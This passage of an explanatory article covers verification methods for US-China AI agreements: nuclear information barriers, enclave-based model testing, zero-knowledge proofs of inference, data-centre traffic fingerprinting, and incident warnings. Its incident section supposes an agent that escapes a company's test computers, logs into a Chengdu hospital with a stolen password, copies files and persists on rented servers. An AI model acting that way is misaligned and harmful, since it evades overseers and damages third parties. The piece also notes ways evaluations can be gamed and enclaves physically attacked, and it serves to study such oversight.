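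Britain and Norway rehearsed this kind of visit in June 2009, as they describe in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). They wanted to find out how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear weapon without learning the weapon's design. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the country that owned the bomb, and British officials played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation specialising in verification, observed the exercise.

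In the exercise, the hosts asked for each inspector's CV and checked identities at the entrance to the secure area. They collected phones and watches, issued numbered notepads, and read the notes before anyone left. Host staff took all the measurements while the inspectors watched. American and Chinese engineers could begin in the same way, by rehearsing a test on an open-weight model that both already have. The precautions had drawbacks for the inspectors, who relied on equipment supplied by the hosts and did not check during the exercise whether it was genuine. Searches also cannot stop visitors from leaving with what they remember.

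Joint software raises the opposite worry, that a partner has hidden a flaw in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying significant bounties to outsiders who find bugs. Each government could then build its own copy from the published code and check that the copies match exactly. This would expose a secretly altered copy, but not a subtle flaw that was in the published code from the start. A government that found such a flaw might keep quiet to use it later, so a bounty works best when many independent people examine the code.

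### How nuclear inspectors hide a measurement

An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway jointly designed one, and each built a prototype. In their device, a detector records the energies of gamma rays from a sealed container, and a program compares them with those of the declared material. The device shows a green light if enough of the material is present and a red light if not, then deletes the measurements.

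An inspector has little reason to trust a coloured light if the other side built the device alone. Hoibraten (2011), in slides on the project, noted that a barrier is "only as good as the level of trust placed in it". The partners therefore designed the device together from ordinary commercial parts and made it modular. Inspectors could ask the host to swap a module, then take the old one away to examine.

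That trust has been hard to establish. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues point out in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that the host could tamper with the electronics and the inspector could use them to spy. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) says that nobody can yet physically inspect every feature of a modern digital chip, and describes an analogue circuit with no software as an alternative.

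Philippe and colleagues avoided recording the secret. Their detectors form bubbles when neutrons hit them. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to form 400 bubbles in one detector. The host secretly puts 800 bubbles in that detector beforehand. When the inspectors shine neutrons through the warhead, the total comes to about 1,200, the number the neutrons alone would form with nothing in the way. Every detector gives that total, apart from random variation, so the inspectors learn only that the object matches.

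A dishonest host could prepare some detectors to match a fake. The inspectors therefore choose at random which detectors to use with the object under inspection and which to use with a warhead they already know is genuine. If the object is a fake and the measurements are accurate, the host has at best an even chance of escaping detection in each round. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of never being caught is less than one in a thousand. The researchers tested the method on blocks of steel and aluminium, not on warheads.

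The bomb-test measurements of 1988 showed the value of agreeing on one question beforehand. AI researchers can take two more ideas from nuclear barriers, which are to build the device together and to let the inspector choose at random. These barriers also show how long this can take. Fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018).

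### Testing a model without receiving its weights

The simplest AI test leaves the model on its owner's computers. The tester sends questions over the internet and scores the model's answers. Government institutes already test models this way, and it requires little beyond computing power and the testers' time.

But the owner can read all the questions and later train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models. The owner could also connect the tester to a safer model than the one its customers use. The owner's main risk is that the tester keeps the answers and uses them for distillation.

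If the tester never connects to the model and the company reports its own results, outsiders have even less evidence to rely on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported tests as highly feasible but says they provide very little confidence on their own. Rivals could still start with them, because the reports would at least show whether the two sides measure the same thing.

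### Running the test inside protected hardware

Some processors can encrypt a program's memory so that even the operator of the data centre cannot read it. Engineers call the protected area a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, researchers used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model whose weights are secret. A test on their design runs as follows:

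1. The model's owner and the tester agree on the test, and one of them rents a protected machine.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides compare this with the fingerprint they expect, to make sure that nobody has added a program that copies data out.
3. The owner sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may stay hidden if the enclave can confirm that those parts only perform permitted operations.
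5. After both approve, the machine runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered dangers including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. AVERI, an American institute for independent AI testing, scored the answers, and Singapore's safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

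The pilot did not meet all of its designers' conditions. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code relied on private components it could not inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the data centre and provided the service that checked the chip's signature. AVERI evidently trusted Google enough for this purpose, but a Chinese institute would have little reason to. The protection works only if the chip manufacturer and the data-centre operator do not conspire. If both are American, a Chinese tester has to believe that the US government would not force them to. An American company asked to use Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre would have the same doubt about the Chinese government.

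Physical access is another weakness. In 2025 researchers disclosed practical attacks in which someone attaches a device to a machine's memory and extracts secrets from the enclave, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). The paper notes that such attacks are harder in tightly guarded data centres. Guards who work for the rival would offer little protection, so American and Chinese partners would probably need to guard the machine together.

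Another limit is size, since the pilot used a single H100 and the largest models need many chips working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes protected hardware as better suited to small tests than to checking whole training runs. A small test can be more useful if the chip also takes a fingerprint of the weights, because customers or inspectors could later check that the company had released the model it tested. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing such results in a public registry.

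### Proving a result without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. An AI company could use one to show that a particular secret model gave particular answers. It would first share a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment. If the company later changed the weights, they would no longer match the commitment.

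The company then runs the model, records every intermediate value, and rewrites the calculation as equations in whole numbers. A language model mostly multiplies and adds, so many of the claims to prove are about very long sums. The sumcheck protocol reduces a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the company answers with a simple formula. If the company starts from a false total, it will almost certainly contradict itself. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a table that both sides accept.

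Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that it takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed one passage of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving the results of a test with a thousand such passages would keep one processor busy for more than nine days, and frontier models are far larger. Proving a single step of further training takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

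Newer methods are faster but have limits. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a finished model does on text chosen by an auditor. The parts of the calculation it covers took 131 seconds for a 512-token passage and a 13-billion-weight model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the company's work to milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's weights. That would suit an open-weight Chinese model much better than a closed American one.

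The great advantage of zero-knowledge proofs for rivals is that nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer, but the proofs protect only the side that produces them. The company runs the model itself, so it sees the test questions, and a Chinese institute would not want to send it a list of questions about pathogens. A valid proof also doesn't show whether the questions were good or whether customers use the same model.

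### Checking a whole data centre

Governments that agreed to limit some kinds of AI development would have to check more than one test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that fingerprints all traffic in and out of a data centre and sends only the fingerprints to the foreign verifier. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can make sure that no secrets leave. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must produce the matching records at a secure site that checks them without showing them to the verifier. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

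This resembles a nuclear information barrier, and it needs no processor that both sides trust. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They have published only a design, and it assumes that inspectors would notice a hidden cable or radio. An owner could also run a forbidden project and keep the results inside the building.

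| Method | Whom the partners must trust | Cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the owner's servers | The owner | Low | In regular use |
| Protected hardware | The chip manufacturer and the data-centre operator | Under 5% more computing, plus legal and code review | Pilot with a small model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound | Minutes per passage for a medium-sized model | Research |
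| Data-centre gateway | Whoever guards the site | A small team for some months to build a demonstration | Design |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that cheats could get around technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work could begin sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. An employee who reported a violation to a foreign government would take a grave personal risk, particularly in China.

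### What an incident warning must contain

A warning of an AI accident needs none of this technology, so it is a practical place to start. The table shows a warning that Washington could send to Beijing if an agent escaped from an American company's test computers and entered the booking system of a hospital in Chengdu.

| Item | What the warning says | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | First entry at 02:10 UTC on 3 March, discovered at 05:40 | How the company detects escapes |
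| Systems affected | The hospital's booking server, and the internet addresses the agent used | The hospital's passwords and defences |
| Behaviour | Logged in with a stolen password, copied files, tried to create accounts | The model's weights, training methods and test scores |
| Containment | Company stopped the agent at 05:55, but two copies may still be running on rented servers | The company's other security arrangements |

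The hospital can act on this at once by blocking the addresses and changing its passwords. The agent's records may describe the hospital's defences. The company should give those details only to the hospital, since officials in either capital could use them for an attack.

The line on behaviour is the hardest to write without giving away an unreleased model's abilities. An entry such as "logged in with a stolen password" reveals little. But if the agent had found an unknown flaw in the hospital's software, the details would show how capable the model was and give readers a way to attack. Washington could tell Beijing which product to disconnect and send the technical details only to the product's maker. China's 2021 regulation would allow a Chinese company to send such details to a foreign maker.

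The experts VOA interviewed disagreed about which accidents should trigger a warning, but their thresholds could suit different cases. Paul Triolo's threshold, an agent entering the other country's systems without permission, fits the Chengdu example, since each government would want to hear about even a minor intrusion into its own networks. Kyle Chan's higher threshold, serious physical or economic harm, would suit accidents at home that might spread, because neither government would want to report every fault in its own laboratories.

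Triolo's other two conditions, domestic reporting duties and dedicated technical staff, determine how fast a warning can travel. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but generally gives them 15 days. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but the operator reporting the incident is its victim and may not know that an AI agent was responsible. A national rule for the incident channel would have to cover the developer and set a deadline of hours. The staff would also need to include engineers who could answer questions at night, such as whether the two missing copies can still reach the internet.

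VOA's experts suggested the governments could begin by exchanging information about recent incidents. Officials could describe the Hugging Face break-in using the table's format and see whether the other side's engineers understood it. Much about that case is already public, so the exercise would reveal little.

### Telling a true warning from a deceptive one

A government might send a false alarm through the channel to make its rival shut down a working system or reveal how it responds. It might also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. A secure line with agreed codes would prove who sent the message, but not that it was true.

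False alarms are easier to detect because the receiver can check the warning against its own records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think a warning has an 80 percent chance of being honest. An honest warning would match the hospital's logs 90 percent of the time, and a false alarm would match them 10 percent of the time. If the logs match the warning, the chance that it is honest rises to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 97 percent.

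The same check is useless against an attack presented as an accident. The intrusion happened in both cases, so the logs match just as often whether it was deliberate or not, and the chance stays at 80 percent. The receiver has to consider the agent's behaviour instead. An agent that wandered through a hospital, a shop and a university looks more like an accident than one that went straight to a missile laboratory. An accident is also more plausible if the sender gave its warning before the victim noticed anything, or if the agent did similar damage in the sender's own country. A patient attacker could fake some of these signs, but that would usually take time or mean giving up part of the operation.

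The sender can make it harder to lie later by including a fingerprint of the agent's full activity log with the first message. If doubts arise, the receiver could choose passages at random for a neutral expert to read and check against the fingerprint. This would catch a sender who invented a story afterwards, but not one who had prepared a false log in advance.

Receivers can also limit what a sender could gain by lying. Searching their own logs, blocking the listed addresses and changing passwords do little harm if the warning is false. Officials in Beijing could take these steps within minutes and spend the following days working out whether Washington had told the truth. Receivers should not install software the sender offers as a remedy, or reply with a map of their network.
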